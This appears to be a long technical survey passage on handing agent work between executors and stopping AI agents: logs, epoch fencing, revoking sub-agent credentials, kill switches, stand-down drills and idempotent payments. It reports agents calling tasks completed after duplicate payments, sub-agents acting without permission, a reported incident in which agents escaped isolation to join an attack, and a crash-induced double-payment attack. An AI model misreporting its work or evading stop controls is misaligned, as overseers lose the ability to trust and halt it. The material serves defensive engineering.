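The model can still repeat the interrupted action. If it treats a successful payment as failed and sends it again, the customer pays twice. Balakrishnan and colleagues accept that recovery based on a model's judgement can't guarantee a clean result.

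The special entry marks the change of executor in the log, but it can't stop an old executor that has already read its commit. The preprint therefore requires outside services either to reject the old executor's calls, which they can do with an epoch check, or to tolerate repeated calls.

Idempotency keys and epoch checks aren't equivalent when a supervisor has changed the instructions. If executors A and B both try to deploy version 2.0 with the same idempotency key, the service deploys it once. But if B's task is now to deploy version 2.1, A's request for 2.0 is a separate operation with its own key, and the service would accept it unless an epoch check blocked it.

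### One agent acting alone

Balakrishnan and colleagues first assume that only the agent's executor changes the environment. Under that assumption, the log is a complete record of how the environment reached its current state, as long as the executor does exactly what each intention describes.

Users, scheduled jobs and other agents also change real environments. Suppose a voter sees one item left in stock and approves an action that subtracts one. Before the executor acts, another program sells the item. The executor then reduces the stock to −1, although the voter's information was correct when it voted.

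A voter therefore can't safely rely on the current state of the environment. It can instead check the action, for example by requiring code that subtracts one only if the stock is still above zero. LogAct's safety guarantee is narrower when other programs can change the environment. If the voters are right, the agent's own action won't turn a safe state into an unsafe one, but another program still might.

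A team could keep several agents from interfering with each other by giving each one its own part of the data, sending all database work through one agent, or using locks. Voters would also have to check that each action followed the chosen scheme. The preprint leaves to future work the details of how agents with separate logs should share an environment.

### Logging overhead and a recovery test

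The researchers measured the overhead on a small job in which an agent wrote, compiled and ran a C program. The job took 30 seconds and produced about 80 kilobytes of log, including 70 kilobytes of the agent's initial instructions. Waiting for the model took most of the time, even when the log was on a remote service spread over several regions.

In the recovery test, an agent had to compute a checksum, a short code that identifies a file's contents, for each of 2,000 folders. The job usually took one or two minutes. On the eighth run, the agent wrote unusually slow code and exceeded a three-minute limit. It had completed 1,184 folders when it was killed. A new agent then received the first agent's recorded intentions and an instruction to continue without repeating work and to fix any obvious cause of the slowness.

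The new agent spent 31 seconds finding out what remained and writing faster code, which then processed the other 816 folders in 0.36 seconds. The log helped the agent see what its predecessor had been trying to do and why it was slow.

But the log didn't show how far the old worker had got, so the new agent counted the lines in the output file to find out. A single intention can contain a whole program, so one log entry may cover hundreds of effects. If the old worker had been sending e-mails and had kept no list of recipients, the new agent couldn't have told from the log where to resume.

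This was one run of a task that is harmless to repeat, and the old worker was already dead. None of the experiments tests a takeover while the old driver or executor is still running. The driver and executor also shared a process environment in the tests, although LogAct's purpose-built version can separate them.

### Durable execution

Durable execution is a more established way to continue a program after a crash. A developer writes the overall procedure as a workflow and puts the actions that touch the outside world into separate functions, which the workflow engine Temporal calls activities. The engine saves each activity's result in a history. After a crash, another machine runs the workflow code again from the start. According to Temporal's *Activity Definition*, completed activities don't run again during this replay; the engine supplies their saved results instead.

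For an agent, the history also has to include the model's responses. Otherwise, the model might choose to deploy version 2.0 before the crash and 2.1 during the replay. *Tracking State Footprints*, an October 2026 preprint on how agents could use transactions, proposes saving every model output and tool response so that a replayed task follows its earlier path up to the point of failure.

Balakrishnan and colleagues object that durable execution requires developers to define a program's possible paths and undo steps in advance, whereas an agent decides what to do as it goes. Their point about undo steps is strong, but the one about paths seems weaker, because a developer can define a simple loop that gets an action from the model and runs it. That loop will replay the same way if the history includes the model's responses.

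Replay can preserve stale authority as well as finished work. If an activity checked the approval at 15 s and it was live, a replay the next morning will return the same result without querying the approval service again. The developer has to add a fresh check before the effect or leave the check to the sink.

Automatic retries can also create the two-worker problem. According to Temporal's *Activity Execution*, the engine can't directly detect that a worker has lost a task, so it relies on a time limit. If the limit passes while A is only suspended, Temporal may start a second attempt alongside the first. Temporal guarantees that the workflow will observe the activity as completed exactly once, but warns that the activity itself may run several times.

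A replay can avoid duplicate effects and still make the audit record of an approval wrong. *Resume Means Resume* (preprint, August 2026) describes a gate that receives the same human approval twice and returns its saved result the second time. The effect happens only once, but the gate has accepted one approval as permission for two resumptions.

### Temporal's results in the stop tests

Khan ran his stop-control tests on Temporal as well as on the six agent frameworks. He allowed each activity only one attempt, so that automatic retries couldn't cause a failure.

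| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| An activity finishes before an approval wait, and a new worker then replays the whole history | The effect happened once |
| An activity runs in a parallel branch during an approval wait | The effect happened before the decision, and a rejection couldn't prevent it |
| The caller cancels a blocking activity that sends no heartbeats | The effect happened after the caller learned of the cancellation |
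| The caller cancels the same activity, but with heartbeats | No effect |
| An activity exceeds its time limit | The effect happened after the caller learned of the timeout |

Saved results therefore prevent the repeated effects that Khan found in LangGraph, but they don't stop another branch from causing a new effect. Cancellation worked only with heartbeats because Temporal delivers the cancellation through them.

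Khan doesn't count these results as violations of Temporal's guarantees, because the documentation never implies that an approval wait pauses other branches, and it describes cancellation as cooperative. When he put SoundGate in front of the activities, it held the parallel effect until the decision and blocked it after a rejection.

The replay test covers an activity whose result was already in the history. The tests allowed only one attempt per activity, so they couldn't produce the duplicate that Temporal warns about, which happens when an action is retried because a worker finished it but crashed before reporting it.

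### What a log costs

Saving entries to disk before acting takes time, but a busy log can save many entries together. Khan measured 124 requests a second for the crash-proof version of SoundGate with a single client, and about 12,000 with 128 clients.

Recovery can be fast even with a large log. SoundGate rebuilt its state from 1.7 million entries in 1.7 to 3.3 seconds. It skips an incomplete final entry, which a crash can leave behind, but won't start if an earlier entry is damaged, because it might lose a cancellation and release an effect that it should block. If agents need a log entry before every action, they have to stop whenever the log is unavailable.

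Developers must choose how much work each entry covers. Temporal gives the example of an activity that reads a database, calls a service and writes a file. If the write fails, a retry repeats all three steps. With three separate activities, the engine repeats only the failed one, but the history grows longer.

### Effects that happen just before their record

No log can save its own entry and change an unrelated outside service in one atomic step. A deployment with a log entry before and after it goes through these stages:

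1. The harness saves "deployment started".
2. It sends the request.
3. The service deploys the new version.
4. The harness receives the reply and saves "deployment completed".

An agent logs "deployment started", deploys the new version, and then logs the result. If the machine crashes after the first step, or after the second but before the third, the log contains only "deployment started". The next owner can tell from that entry that the new version may be live, but not whether it is.

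AWS's *Idempotency and retries*, a guide to durable execution on Amazon's cloud, describes two settings for running a step. By default, the software runs the step without waiting for the log entry marking its start to be saved, and runs it again after an interruption. This is suitable only for steps that are safe to repeat. In the stricter setting, the software saves the entry before running the step, and reports an interrupted step instead of repeating it. To prevent a second run, the developer must also turn off retries, because the stricter setting only prevents repeats within a single attempt.

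The strict setting without retries makes a step run at most once, rather than exactly once as the guide claims, because a crash just after the start entry could prevent the step from running.

An idempotency key makes an action safe to repeat if the outside service recognises the key. Temporal suggests building the key from the identifiers of the workflow run and the activity, which stay the same across retries. AWS advises developers to generate the key inside a recorded step, because a key generated elsewhere changes on replay.

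*Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, an August 2026 preprint, tested a durable record of permissions with a service that didn't recognise repeated requests. When an effect came before its receipt, the effect happened twice. The record could limit which requests the system admitted, but it couldn't make the service carry out each one only once.

Without a usable key, the next owner has to check the outside service for evidence of what happened. *Tracking State Footprints* proposes that services confirm when an effect is durable and visible, not just that they accepted the request. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) points out that an immediate check can miss an effect that appears later. *Agent libOS*, a June 2026 preprint, blocks automatic replay until a separate procedure has found enough evidence.

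## Withdrawing authority from sub-agents and their credentials

An agent often hands parts of its task to sub-agents, which may have their own processes and credentials. If the task is given to another agent, the supervisor has to withdraw the sub-agents' authority too, because stopping the original agent doesn't do this.

### What survives when only the agent stops

In a variant of the running example, agent A stays awake. It holds the deployment task under epoch 7 and at 10 s starts two sub-agents on other machines. A1 changes the database. A2 writes the release announcement and queues it in the mail service for the next morning. At 65 s the supervisor kills A's process and gives the task to agent B, but does nothing else.

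Each sub-agent has an access token, a string it sends with every request to prove it has permission. A2 also has a copy of A's refresh token, a longer-lived credential that A2 can exchange for new access tokens.

| Part of the chain | State just after 65 s | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Stopped | Already over |
| Sub-agent A1 | Running, with a 300-second access token issued at 10 s | The token works until 310 s |
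| Sub-agent A2 | Running, and able to renew its own access | Until the refresh token expires or someone revokes it |
| The announcement | Waiting in the queue | Until the mail service sends it |
| The database's saved answer that A1 may write | Stored at 60 s for 30 seconds | Until 90 s, even if someone revokes A1's token sooner |

A2 is the most troublesome because nothing ends its access early. The Decentralized Identity Foundation wants standards to treat a credential's lifetime separately from a mission's, because refreshing a credential at 3 a.m. doesn't reapprove the mission.

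The supervisor may not know that A1 and A2 exist. The Foundation uses the term "shadow delegate" for a tool or process that an agent brings in without the user's permission. A shadow delegate can't do more than the agent could, but the audit log may show only ordinary activity by the authorized agent. Banning delegation would probably make matters worse, because agents would share credentials instead. If A1 and A2 both used A's token, nobody could cut off one without cutting off the other.

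The harness should therefore record each sub-agent, its parent and its credentials before starting it. If the supervisor kills sub-agent A1 before its parent A, A may treat this as a crash and start a replacement. It is safer to block new credentials for the task, then stop A, then withdraw authority from each recorded sub-agent and check for any that started in the meantime.

### How long a withdrawn credential keeps working

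A service can learn in four main ways that a credential is no longer valid. The times below do not cover requests the service has already accepted.

| Method | Longest time a withdrawn credential works | Example | If the issuer can't be reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short lifetime | The full lifetime plus clock error | 300 s, with each clock wrong by up to 0.5 s: 301 s | Agents can't renew, so even healthy ones stop when their tokens expire |
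| Central lookup on each use | As long as the service reuses a saved answer | Answers saved for 30 s: 30 s | The service must refuse every request or accept tokens it can't check |
| Pushed revocation event | The delivery time, or the remaining lifetime if the event gets lost | 2 s normally, up to an hour with one-hour tokens | No events arrive, and withdrawn tokens work until they expire |
| Task epoch in the credential | Until the service has saved a higher rejection floor | Order sent at 65.0 s, saved at 65.2 s: 0.2 s | The service still enforces its last floor, but a new one may not arrive |

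With **short lifetimes**, a service needs no list of revoked tokens and can check a token's expiry time without contacting anyone. However, frequent renewals put more load on the issuer. A thousand agents make about three renewals a second with 300-second tokens and about 17 with 60-second tokens.

A short token lifetime ends an agent's authority only if the issuer refuses to renew the token. Suppose the original agent A, asleep from 20 s to 110 s, had a token that expired at 60 s. The deployment service would refuse A's first request after waking. Many client programs respond to an expired token by fetching a new one and trying again, so A could still deploy if nobody had told the issuer about the reassignment.

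Delegation can stretch the time further. Suppose A gets a 300-second token at 0 s. A1 exchanges it for a new 300-second token at 299 s, and A2 exchanges that one at 598 s. A2's token then lasts until 898 s, although the supervisor may have withdrawn the task at 1 s. With *n* tokens in such a chain, each lasting *L* seconds, the total approaches

n × L

To prevent this, the issuer can check the task at every exchange, or set each new token to expire no later than the one it came from.

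A central lookup is the most direct way to check whether a credential is still valid, but it makes every service depend on the issuer. The Decentralized Identity Foundation observes that most systems carry on when they can't complete a check. It wants them to refuse the request by default, with deliberate exceptions for cases such as emergency access. This seems right for a deployment, since a delayed release usually does less harm than an unauthorized one.

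**A pushed event** avoids the lookup, but a service that receives no events can't tell whether nobody has revoked anything or the connection has failed. The issuer can reduce this uncertainty by sending a regular signal. If the service stops accepting tokens after 30 seconds without a signal, a lost event leaves a withdrawn token usable for only about 30 seconds. The Foundation expects two existing standards for sharing security events, CAEP and SSF, to carry such messages, but it finds that a standard source of information about missions is missing. In the example, some component would have to publish an event when the supervisor gives A's task to B.

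**A task epoch** works like the fencing described earlier, except that the issuer signs the task's name and epoch into the credential. If A1's and A2's tokens also carry epoch 7, a service that raises its minimum accepted epoch to 8 refuses both, even if nobody knows they exist. The method fails at any service that checks only the signature and expiry time, so it makes sense to give the credentials a short lifetime as well.

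### Tokens that holders can narrow offline

With some kinds of token, such as Macaroons and Biscuits, an agent can make a weaker copy for a sub-agent without contacting the issuer. This suits delegation well, because A can give A1 access to only the database.

A macaroon does this with a keyed hash, a short code that only someone with the right key can compute. The issuer starts with a secret key *K* and an identifier for the token. Each holder can add a restriction *r* by using the previous code as the next key:

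s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

sᵢ = HMAC(sᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

A receives s₀, adds the restriction "database only", computes s₁, and gives A1 the identifier, the restriction and s₁. A1 can add more restrictions but can't remove this one, because that would require s₀, and the hash can't be reversed to recover s₀ from s₁. A service that has *K* recomputes the codes and accepts the macaroon only if the last code matches and the request meets every restriction.

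The same independence makes A1's copy hard to withdraw, because the issuer has no record of it. The issuer can block the original identifier, but this also blocks A, A2 and every other holder of a token derived from that original. If B's token also came from it, B would lose access just as it took over.

Biscuits allow a more precise withdrawal. They use public-key signatures, so services can check them without a shared secret. Each block of restrictions added to make a copy has its own revocation identifier, and blocking that identifier blocks the copy and any further copies made from it. But the operator has to know the identifier. A made the copy offline, so if A has crashed and left no record, the operator may have to block the original instead. Every service also needs an up-to-date list of blocked identifiers, which loses part of the advantage of checking tokens offline.

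Putting the task epoch in the original token solves much of this. Holders can't remove the epoch, so every copy carries epoch 7, and a single change to a service's floor makes that service reject them all. The change can't exempt individual agents, so if B wants A1 to finish the database work, the supervisor has to issue A1 a new token under epoch 8.

### Transaction Tokens for Agents

A proposed extension to the access standard OAuth defines short-lived signed tokens that each cover one transaction. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) adds information about the agents involved. It is version 03 of an individual Internet-Draft with informational status, dated October 2026 and due to expire on 4 May 2027. No working group has adopted it under that name.

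The basic token already names the user, the transaction and the permitted scope. Raut's addition records four main things:

- the agent that started the chain
- the agent that most recently obtained the token
- the number of agents the chain has passed through
- optionally, the lowest level of assurance among those agents

If A calls a service through A1, A first gets a token with a count of one. A1 then asks a central token service for a replacement that keeps A as the originator, names A1 as the current agent and raises the count to two. The user and the transaction stay the same, and the scope can only shrink. If A1 skips this step and forwards A's token, the count stays at one and the token doesn't record A1's involvement.

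The draft's example token lasts 300 seconds. None of the fields the draft defines for agents records a task's owner or epoch, and its rules for issuing and replacing tokens include no step for when a task is reassigned. A service that received A1's token at 110 s would therefore be unable to tell from the token that the task had been reassigned at 65 s.

The token can also carry a session identifier, which helps a team find the right run for debugging or revocation. Services must not use it to decide whether to allow a request, because the agent's own software supplies it. If work returns to an earlier worker, A, and its new run uses the same agent identifier as its first, only the session identifier would distinguish the two runs, and the service must not rely on it for authorization.

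The draft could still support revocation in two ways. The token service should log every exchange, including intermediate agents that no longer appear in the token, so an operator could find sub-agents that the supervisor didn't know about. Raut also advises services to look up changeable facts about an agent in a separate store, because a token only records them as they were when it was issued. An operator could keep each task's current epoch there, but would have to design that check, since the draft doesn't specify the store's interface.

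Raut wants ordinary code to handle all credentials and keep them out of the model's context, which helps whichever method an operator chooses. A model then can't paste its token into a message to another agent and create a copy that nobody has recorded.

### What a kill switch for credentials stops

Identity providers now sell controls for cutting off an agent. Okta, which sells login and permission software to companies, describes the kill switch in its product for AI agents as a manual procedure. An administrator disables the agent's record, the linked application and the authorization server that issues its tokens. The agent then can't get new tokens, but it can use its existing ones until they expire or an administrator revokes them separately.

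As of June 2026, nothing triggered the switch automatically. Okta said that automatic triggers were planned, and advised customers who needed a fast response to set up monitoring alerts and written instructions for staff. An agent could therefore keep working for as long as staff took to respond, plus up to the lifetime of its token. If tokens last an hour and an administrator uses the switch ten minutes after an alert, an agent that renewed its token just before then could keep working until 70 minutes after the alert.

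Okta's switch also covers only one agent's record. If A1 and A2 have their own records, the administrator has to find and disable those too. Disabling a shared authorization server would stop A1 and A2 from getting tokens, but it would also stop other agents that use the server, possibly including B.

Many agents also use API keys, which an outside provider issues and may never expire. In IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent*, Shanti Greene of the software company AnswerRocket advises giving each agent its own key and disabling that key on the provider's platform when the agent is retired. Greene's immediate reason is that separate keys show which agent is running up charges. They also let an operator cut off one agent without cutting off the others.

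If the operator can't find every credential, cutting connections may be faster. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* describes August guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which warns that stopping an agent's own processes may not be enough. Emergency controls may also have to restrict network access and break the link between agents and the machines that run their models. A1 could then no longer reach the database or get another model response. However, the announcement would stay in the mail service's queue, and the service could still send it without anything more from A2.

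### Stand-down drills

An operator can test in advance whether these controls work together. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*, published in November 2026, proposes a "stand-down drill" in which testers order an agent to stop, then check that it can no longer access systems and has stopped all activity. The drill must also test agents working as a team.

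The argument for testing agents in teams rests on the July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. During OpenAI's internal security tests, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately communicated through an unauthorized message board, and about 700 joined the attack. This is a good reason to test agents together, but it provides little evidence of how often revocation fails, because those agents got around their isolation rather than simply keeping withdrawn permissions.

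Similar US government guidance appears in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a voluntary list aimed mainly at organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The list recommends verifying containment before agents resume, and its definition of an agent covers systems made of several sub-agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices also include drills and ways to block or terminate agents quickly.

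Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, gives a more detailed procedure for network operators:

1. Ask a test agent to make several harmless simulated changes, including a notice to a supplier and an account update that wait in a queue.
2. Withdraw its permission halfway through.
3. Check independently that the queued actions stopped, the credentials no longer work, the delegated tasks ended and the logs recorded what happened.

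The check has to be independent because the agent's own control panel may be wrong. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes a hypothetical military logistics system whose main interface confirms a stop while a delegated agent keeps redirecting shipments through another service.

For the chain above, testers could send harmless requests with each old token to each service and record when the last one succeeds. This would measure the revocation delay and might show, for example, that the database saves its answers for ten minutes rather than the 30 seconds everyone assumed. The result wouldn't depend on whether the models obeyed, because the testers would send the requests.

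Checking that an agent is "no longer doing anything" is less reliable, because a sub-agent waiting for a slow tool looks the same as one that has stopped. A five-minute drill would also miss the announcement queued for the next morning. The drill has to last longer than the longest credential lifetime and the longest queue delay, or testers have to inspect the queues directly. Testers can check only the credentials and services they know about, so a key that A1 copied to an unlisted machine would still work after a successful drill.

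A few successful drills also don't rule out rare failures. A system that fails in 14% of independent drills would still pass 20 in a row about one time in 20. Faults that depend on timing are especially easy to miss, because an agent seldom pauses between its last check and its request. To test for them, the drill has to suspend an agent at that point and disconnect one of the services before giving the order to stop.

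## Actions already sent when work is reassigned

Raising an agent's epoch or withdrawing its credentials limits what the agent can do from then on. Before repeating anything, the next owner still has to find out what the agent has already done.

Suppose agent A pays a supplier's invoices from a $100 budget. At 19 s its harness sends a $30 payment for invoice 4417, and at 20 s the host suspends the machine before the reply arrives. At 65 s the supervisor gives the task to agent B with epoch 8. B has an invoice marked unpaid and a payment request with no recorded outcome.

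### One missing reply, three possible histories

| What happened to A's request | What B finds if it checks at 70 s | Total paid if B sends its own payment at 75 s |
|---|---|---|
| The network lost it | No payment | $30 |
| The service paid at 20 s, but A never recorded the reply | One payment of $30 | $60 |
| It is delayed, and the service pays at 90 s | No payment | $60 |

If B pays without checking, the supplier gets $60 in two of the three cases. Checking helps only if A's payment has already gone through. In the delayed case, B checks, correctly finds no payment, and pays. A's payment then goes through 15 seconds later.

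Fencing closes part of this gap. Once a payment service has raised its rejection floor to 8, it will refuse A's request if the request arrives after that, but it will still make a payment it has already accepted and queued. The supervisor should therefore raise the floor before B checks for the payment. B can then get a definite answer, provided the service reports pending payments as well as completed ones.

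The September preprint *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* tested nine models as agents in 25,930 simulated episodes. When a payment or other write had gone through and only the reply was lost, the strongest models repeated it in 0.5% of episodes, because they checked first, and weaker models repeated it in 18%. When the request was still on its way, the strongest models caused a duplicate in 56% of episodes. In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed.

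A short proof in the preprint shows that a better model can't solve the delayed case by checking more carefully. The proof compares a world in which A's payment never happens with one in which it happens late. Every check gives the same result in both worlds until the payment becomes visible. An agent that always finishes the job in the first world must pay again by some time *T* after the missing reply. It will also pay again in the second world if the original payment takes longer than *T* plus the lag before payments become visible.

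Waiting works if the service guarantees a maximum delay. If a request can take up to Δ seconds and new payments take up to λ seconds to appear in a search, B has to wait

Δ + λ

seconds after A's request timed out. With a 90-second maximum delay and a 120-second lag, that is 210 seconds. Few services publish such a maximum. When the researchers drew the delays from a range of 40 seconds to two hours, even an hour of waiting per episode prevented fewer duplicates than idempotency keys, which added no delay.

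### A key for the action, whoever sends it

An idempotency key lets B resend the payment without knowing what happened to A's request. If the service has already paid under that key, it returns the original result. If A's request arrives later, the service recognises the key and doesn't pay again.

This works only if A and B use the same key. Jarmak separates the logical work, which the operator wants done once, from an attempt, which is one execution of it. The key has to identify the logical work:

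| How the harness builds the key | A's key | B's key | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent and request number | A-12 | B-1 | $60 |
| Epoch and invoice | 7-invoice-4417 | 8-invoice-4417 | $60 |
| Task and invoice | pay-invoice-4417 | pay-invoice-4417 | $30 |

The epoch should travel with the request as a separate field, so that the key stays the same when the task changes owner.

The service also has to store the key and the payment in one atomic step. If it pays first and crashes before saving the key, it will pay again when B resends the request. If it saves the key first and crashes before paying, it will treat B's request as a repeat and nobody will pay the supplier.

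Services keep keys for a limited time. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design in which the service recognises a repeated key for 24 hours by default. If A's laptop sleeps from Friday to Monday, the service will treat B's request on Monday as new. In the same design, the key is computed from selected fields of the request. If those fields are only the recipient and the amount, the service will treat a second, legitimate $30 payment to the same recipient on the same day as a repeat.

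Adding keys to every type of write cut the share of simulated episodes with duplicates from 28% to 4%. Agents used the keys in 98% of episodes without any other change. The remaining duplicates all occurred when an agent sent its first request without a key or changed the key when it retried. In these tests, each agent had to recover from its own failed request. A successor would find this harder because it must first obtain its predecessor's key.

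### When the model rewrites its request

Some systems build the key from the text of the request. *Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions* (2026) describes a case from May in which an outside program triggered an agent's run, received an error although the run had started, and sent the same message again eight seconds later. The fix stored a hash of the sender and the message for 30 seconds and returned the original response to any repeat. This worked because the program repeated its message byte for byte.

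A language model may not repeat an earlier request word for word. If A writes "Payment for invoice 4417" in the memo field and B writes "Invoice 4417, October", the two requests have different hashes and the service pays both. Even the same model can word a request differently the second time, because small rounding differences in the hardware can change its output.

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a March preprint, shows how a payee could exploit a restore to be paid twice. An agent sends $500 to Bob with a random reference number. Bob also runs a service that the agent uses to confirm receipts, and he makes it return a malformed reply that crashes the agent. The framework restores the agent to a point before the transfer, the model generates a new reference number, and the bank pays Bob another $500. In a test with simulated services, all ten restored runs paid twice, and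 none of the ten runs without a restore did. The model supplied a random reference for each payment, so the repeats didn't depend on subtle changes in wording. A harness that derived the reference from the task would have prevented them.

The same preprint also found that restoring an agent to an earlier state can let it reuse an approval. A manager approves deleting one customer's data, and the agent deletes it. An employee then rewinds the agent to just after the approval and directs it to delete a different customer's data. A server that checked only the approval's signature allowed this in both trials, while one that kept a list of used approvals refused.

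Zheng and colleagues collected at least 45 reports of side-effect problems from 12 agent frameworks. CrewAI users reported e-mails sent again, and users of the automation tool n8n reported repeated charges. The researchers found no framework that guarantees each outside action happens exactly once. The reports show that the problem is widespread but not how often it occurs, and they cover different kinds of faults. For example, judging by its title, the one LiveKit report the researchers cite is about duplicate model requests and doubled token costs, which is a billing problem rather than a repeated outside action.

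Their proposed remedy, ACRFence, would record every irreversible call outside the agent. After a restore, a small language model would compare each new call with the record, ignoring details such as reference numbers and timestamps. It would treat the call in one of three ways:

- If the call has the same purpose as a recorded one, ACRFence returns the recorded response without running it again.
- If the purpose differs, for example because the recipient has changed, ACRFence blocks the call until the agent explicitly starts a new branch of work.
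- If the call reuses a spent approval, ACRFence warns the agent before it tries.

Zheng and colleagues haven't built ACRFence, so its accuracy is unknown, and they acknowledge that the comparing model could misjudge a call or be deliberately tricked. Keys built in ordinary code are safer when the harness can identify which logical action a call belongs to, but it can't always do so. *Agent Mesh* (2026) points out that workflow engines rely on keys that developers supply for steps listed in advance, whereas an agent chooses its steps as it goes. If B decides to pay invoice 4417 in two instalments of $15, a key for the whole invoice blocks the second instalment, and separate keys for each instalment don't match A's original payment.

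### Why a new epoch doesn't free the old budget

Preventing an action from being repeated doesn't show whether the original action happened. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) reports fault tests in which uncertain outcomes stayed uncertain when the researchers removed the step of checking with the outside service. B needs to know the outcome because it affects how much money is left.

In an October preprint on tracking what agents may spend, Zhu and Wang show what can go wrong when a controller reclaims a worker's allowance without knowing whether its payment went through. In their example, two workers are each allowed one payment. Worker B makes its payment. Worker A sends one too, but the reply is lost, so the controller assumes A has stopped running and returns its allowance to the shared budget. B spends that allowance as well, and then A's payment completes, so the workers have made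 three payments when they were allowed two.

Their remedy is to keep an uncertain charge in the accounts at its maximum amount. Every dollar of the budget is in exactly one of six states:

available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued

Money is in transit while it moves between agents. It is reserved once an agent has planned a payment, and quarantined from just before the payment request could be sent until the request's outcome is known. The controller can release reserved money if its own records show that the request could never have been sent. A timeout, an expired lease or a new epoch is not sufficient grounds for releasing quarantined money.

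When A disappears, $70 of its budget is available and $30 is quarantined. To move the money to B, the system closes A's generation, meaning the budget as A held it under its old epoch:

1. It raises the rejection floor at every gateway that guards A's payments, so A can't start new ones.
2. It settles every transfer of budget that A had started to another agent, as either accepted or cancelled.
3. It settles every payment A may have sent, using a signed receipt, a signed proof that the payment can't happen, or a decision to write the money off.
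4. In a single step, it closes A's generation and moves only the money known to be free into a new generation for B.

The proof in step 3 must show both that the gateway never accepted the request and that it has raised its floor. Without the higher floor, the gateway could correctly report that it had not accepted the request and then accept it a second later.

| Outcome of A's $30 payment | What the controller does | Budget for B |
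|---|---|---|
| A receipt shows a charge of $30 | Commits $30 | $70 |
| A receipt shows a charge of only $22 | Commits $22 and frees $8 | $78 |
| The gateway proves that the payment can't happen | Frees $30 | $100 |
| Nobody can find out, and an administrator writes it off | Forfeits $30 for good | $70 |
| Nobody can find out, and nobody decides | Keeps $30 quarantined | Nothing yet |

If the controller had refunded the $30 on a timeout, B could have spent $100 and A's late payment would have brought the total to $130.

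In the last row, one unresolved payment also locks up the other $70. Zhu and Wang let a cancelled branch of work return its unaffected balance while the uncertain charge stays recorded, but their transfer rules require the $70 to move before the epoch changes. A supervisor that expects a payment service to respond slowly should therefore move the free balance first, if it can still reach the records that hold it.

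Their idempotency keys also include the generation, so B can't resend A's payment under its own key. B has to wait until A's payment is settled under the old key.

Small-scale tests support the accounting rules. An exhaustive search of a simplified model's 16,592 states found no overspending. The researchers then ran ten scenarios with real databases, each starting with $100 and two permitted calls, and killed a process nine times at awkward moments. A separate checker found no violation, even when the gateway had accepted a payment before the epoch change and the payment finished afterwards. The checker also caught a deliberately faulty version that refunded on timeout.

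The experiments ran on one computer, without a language model or a real payment provider. The guarantee needs a gateway that caps each charge and can prove what happened, which many payment services don't offer. Both authors work for Accentrust, which develops governance software for agents, and they haven't released the code.

### Holding back what nobody can undo

An agent that hasn't yet sent its irreversible requests leaves fewer uncertain outcomes behind. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, preprint, February 2026) groups an agent's actions into a transaction and treats each action according to whether it can be undone.

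In the Atomix example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, then e-mails a confirmation. Atomix makes the bookings immediately because the agent can cancel them. It holds the e-mail and reports to the agent only that the message is queued. If every booking succeeds, Atomix sends the e-mail. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other bookings in reverse order and discards the e-mail.

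Atomix also waits to complete a transaction until the program that coordinates the agents confirms that no earlier work on the same resources can still arrive. A suspended agent can delay this confirmation until the coordinator stops waiting for it. The coordinator then has to decide without knowing whether the agent is dead, and a wrong decision breaks the assumption that makes the transaction safe.

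In one test, Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately made 30% of tool calls fail while GPT-4.1 worked on 30 shop tasks from τ-bench. With Atomix, 17 tasks ended correctly with no leftover or repeated effects. A simpler method that replayed from checkpoints managed 16, and six others managed between 0% and 7%. Atomix's advantage over checkpoint replay appeared in a separate test of e-mails that the system should have withheld:

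| Method | E-mails wrongly sent, of 500 |
|---|---|
| No transactions | 500 |
| Undo each step after a failure | 400 |
| Replay from checkpoints | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with the e-mail tool wrongly labelled as reversible | 300 |

Two other methods also scored zero once the researchers wrote special code for the e-mail tool. The last row shows how much Atomix relies on correct labels.

Atomix can't remove the uncertainty about an action it has already released. If the first of two irreversible actions in a transaction succeeds and the second fails, Atomix can only record which one went out. The prototype runs in a single process and isn't claimed to prevent duplicate actions when work moves between machines after a crash.

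### What the successor can do

B can combine several approaches, depending on what the payment service supports:

| Option | When it works | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Query the service | The service shows the payment's true state at once | The payment is still on its way, the search results lag, or there is nothing to search |
| Wait, then query | The service guarantees a maximum delay | There is no guarantee, or the work is urgent |
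| Resend with A's key | The service stores keys together with effects | The key has been lost or has expired, or the instructions have changed |
| Compensate, for example with a refund | The payment has happened and the service can reverse it | The payment hasn't arrived yet, the refund fails, or the action was an e-mail |
| Escalate to a person | The person can see the service's own records | Nobody answers, or the person can see no more than B can |

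If the supervisor lowers the payment to $25 after A has sent its request, resending that request would still pay $30. The payment provider Stripe rejects a reused key if the payment details have changed, so B can't send $25 under A's key. Using a new key risks paying both $30 and $25. B has to settle A's payment first and then pay or recover the difference.

Compensating for a mistake, for example with a refund, doesn't erase it. The supplier may already have acted on the first payment, and the refund may carry a fee. A refund is also a new action with an uncertain outcome, so it needs its own key and permission. If B finds two payments for the invoice and refunds both, the supplier is left unpaid.

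Escalation worked in the LIMBO benchmark, the simulation used in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, but the conditions were favorable. The simulated operator could see the true outcome of every failed write and replied after 15 minutes. A real operator may have to phone the payment provider, and the disputed $30 should stay quarantined until the provider answers.

### What a handover record must contain

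B can use these options only if A's harness has kept the right information. For invoice 4417, the record could look like this:

| Entry | Example | Why B needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Logical action and key | Pay invoice 4417, "pay-invoice-4417" | To resend it as the same action |
| Exact request and destination | $30 to the supplier, through the payment service | To repeat it unchanged or find it in a search |
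| Time sent and epoch | 19 s, epoch 7 | To work out how long to wait |
| Rejection floor | Payment service confirmed 8 at 65 s | To know whether it could still accept A's request |
| Status and evidence | Possibly sent, no receipt | To separate known outcomes from guesses |
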